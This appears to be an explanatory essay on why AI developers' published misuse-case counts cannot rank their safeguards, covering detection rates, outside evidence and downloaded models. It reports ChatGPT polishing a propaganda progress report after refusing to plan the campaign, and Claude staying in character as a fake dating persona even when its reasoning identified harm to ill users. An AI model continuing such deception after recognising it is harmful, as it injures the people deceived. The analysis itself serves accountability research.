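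Only one of Anthropic's cases, which was of distillation, involved Fable or Mythos, its most capable models. This is encouraging but weak evidence that these models' stronger safeguards work, because Fable was publicly available for only the last few months of the period, with an interruption, and Mythos has always had restricted access. Anthropic may also have missed cases.

In OpenAI's clearest example, from October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a covert propaganda campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI banned the account, but only after the model had edited reports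 on this and other operations. The campaign achieved little. By late November, none of its videos that OpenAI found had more than four views.

In one fraud case, individual conversations showed little sign of misuse. A Chinese studio used Claude to run over 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. The studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion chatbot, and neither the deception nor the charges appeared in any one exchange. In a few of the conversations Anthropic sampled, including some where users disclosed serious illness, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character.

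### Why the counts cannot rank developers

The number of cases that a developer publishes depends on three things:

published cases = actual cases × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose one developer has 100 cases of misuse, detects 60% of them and publishes half of those. Another has 300 cases, detects 5% and publishes none:

- first developer: 100 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 30 published cases;
- second developer: 300 × 0.05 × 0 = 0 published cases.

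The second developer has three times as much misuse as the first but no misuse on its public record. If the first developer improved its monitoring and detected 90% of cases, it would publish 45, and a reader who looked only at the count would think its safeguards had become worse.

Readers also can't work out the actual number of misuse cases from the published number. Even if they knew that the first developer published half of the cases it found, they could infer from its 30 published cases only that it had detected 60. Those could be 60% of 100 cases or 10% of 600. The actual number depends on how many people use the model as well as on its safeguards, so a popular model with good safeguards can have more misuse than a little-used one with none.

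Offenders try to avoid detection. A French-speaking activist used stolen API keys to attack European political parties for a month, so the traffic seemed to come from the keys' owners. People in countries that Anthropic doesn't serve have to disguise their location, but this gives the company an extra reason to investigate them. That may be one reason its six conventional weapons cases all come from China, Russia and Yemen.

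Outsiders could help estimate the share of misuse that a developer detects. Suppose police and security firms independently found 20 cases involving the first developer's model, and the developer had already caught 12 of them. That would suggest a detection rate of 60%, so 60 detected cases would imply a total of about 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100. This total would be too low if outsiders and the developer both tended to find the clumsiest offenders. Even so, an estimate like this would be a much better measure of a company's monitoring than the number of cases it chose to describe.

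Case counts also don't show how severe each case was. A campaign whose videos got four views counts as one case, and so does the theft of more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government, which was part of a Russian espionage operation that Anthropic describes. OpenAI rates influence campaigns on a six-point scale by how far they spread, but it is more cautious about how much money scammers take. One group of romance scammers seemed to be taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the figures, which came from the scammers' own messages.

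### Evidence from outside the companies

Police and security firms can find misuse that a developer never reports, but they usually see the crime and not the model used in it. The FBI warned the public about fake law firms that offered to recover money for fraud victims. OpenAI added that the scammers used ChatGPT to translate messages and forge a bar association card. Microsoft's security researchers described an attack through hotel Wi-Fi in July 2026, and Anthropic later linked the method to the Russian espionage group, which was using Claude.

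Sometimes the evidence identifies the model that was misused. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes malware that queries a language model while it runs. Russian state hackers used one such program against Ukraine, and it got its commands from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, through an interface on Hugging Face. The model's name was in the program's code, so investigators could identify it without a report from Alibaba.

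Criminals may also be wrong about which AI they used, because sellers sometimes mislabel their services. In February 2026, Google reported that a criminal service sold as a custom AI actually ran on commercial models. Anthropic found a gang that sold cheap access to "Claude" but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model.

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collect cases largely from news coverage, so they can include developers that publish nothing. This works best when the harm is visible. For instance, anyone on X could see the sexualised images that Grok made of real people, so journalists could report on them without any disclosure from xAI. Someone who quietly uses a model to write malware is unlikely to make the news. Journalists are also more likely to name ChatGPT than a little-known model, so the number of incidents recorded for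 a model partly reflects how well known it is.

Rival developers provide some of the most specific evidence. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it was increasingly finding people who used several AI models, so any one company sees only part of an operation. It learned that the Chinese propagandists were running DeepSeek and Qwen on their own computers because one of them mentioned it to ChatGPT. OpenAI competes with both developers and chooses what to publish, but the detail is plausible, since the campaign continued after ChatGPT refused to plan it. The case also shows that when a strict developer's model refuses a request, the user can turn to another developer's model, and the resulting misuse may not appear in anyone's count.

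### Why downloaded models leave no records

When someone uses Claude or ChatGPT through the company's own service, the company can keep the conversation along with the account, payment details and network address, and its investigators can use them to find related accounts. But some services promise business customers not to retain their conversations, and the covert biology platform used one of these to hide what its scientists were asking.

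Requests to a downloaded model stay on the user's own machine, so DeepSeek may know roughly how often people have downloaded R1, but not what they ask it. It can detect almost no misuse of downloaded copies, so it will have almost no cases to publish, however much misuse there is and however willing it is to report it. The same applies to OpenAI's gpt-oss. If another company hosts the model, as in the Qwen malware case, that company may have records, but the developer usually doesn't.

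DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai cannot report on how people misuse downloaded copies of their models, but they also run services of their own, where they could look for misuse and publish what they find. They have chosen not to publish reports about these services.

Bans don't stop people from using downloaded models either. Anthropic banned a user, probably a consultant in Bamako, who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. The system covers about 25 million SIM cards and can write an intelligence file on any phone number without requiring a court order. It runs entirely on local models, so the ban ended Claude's help with the design but didn't stop the surveillance.
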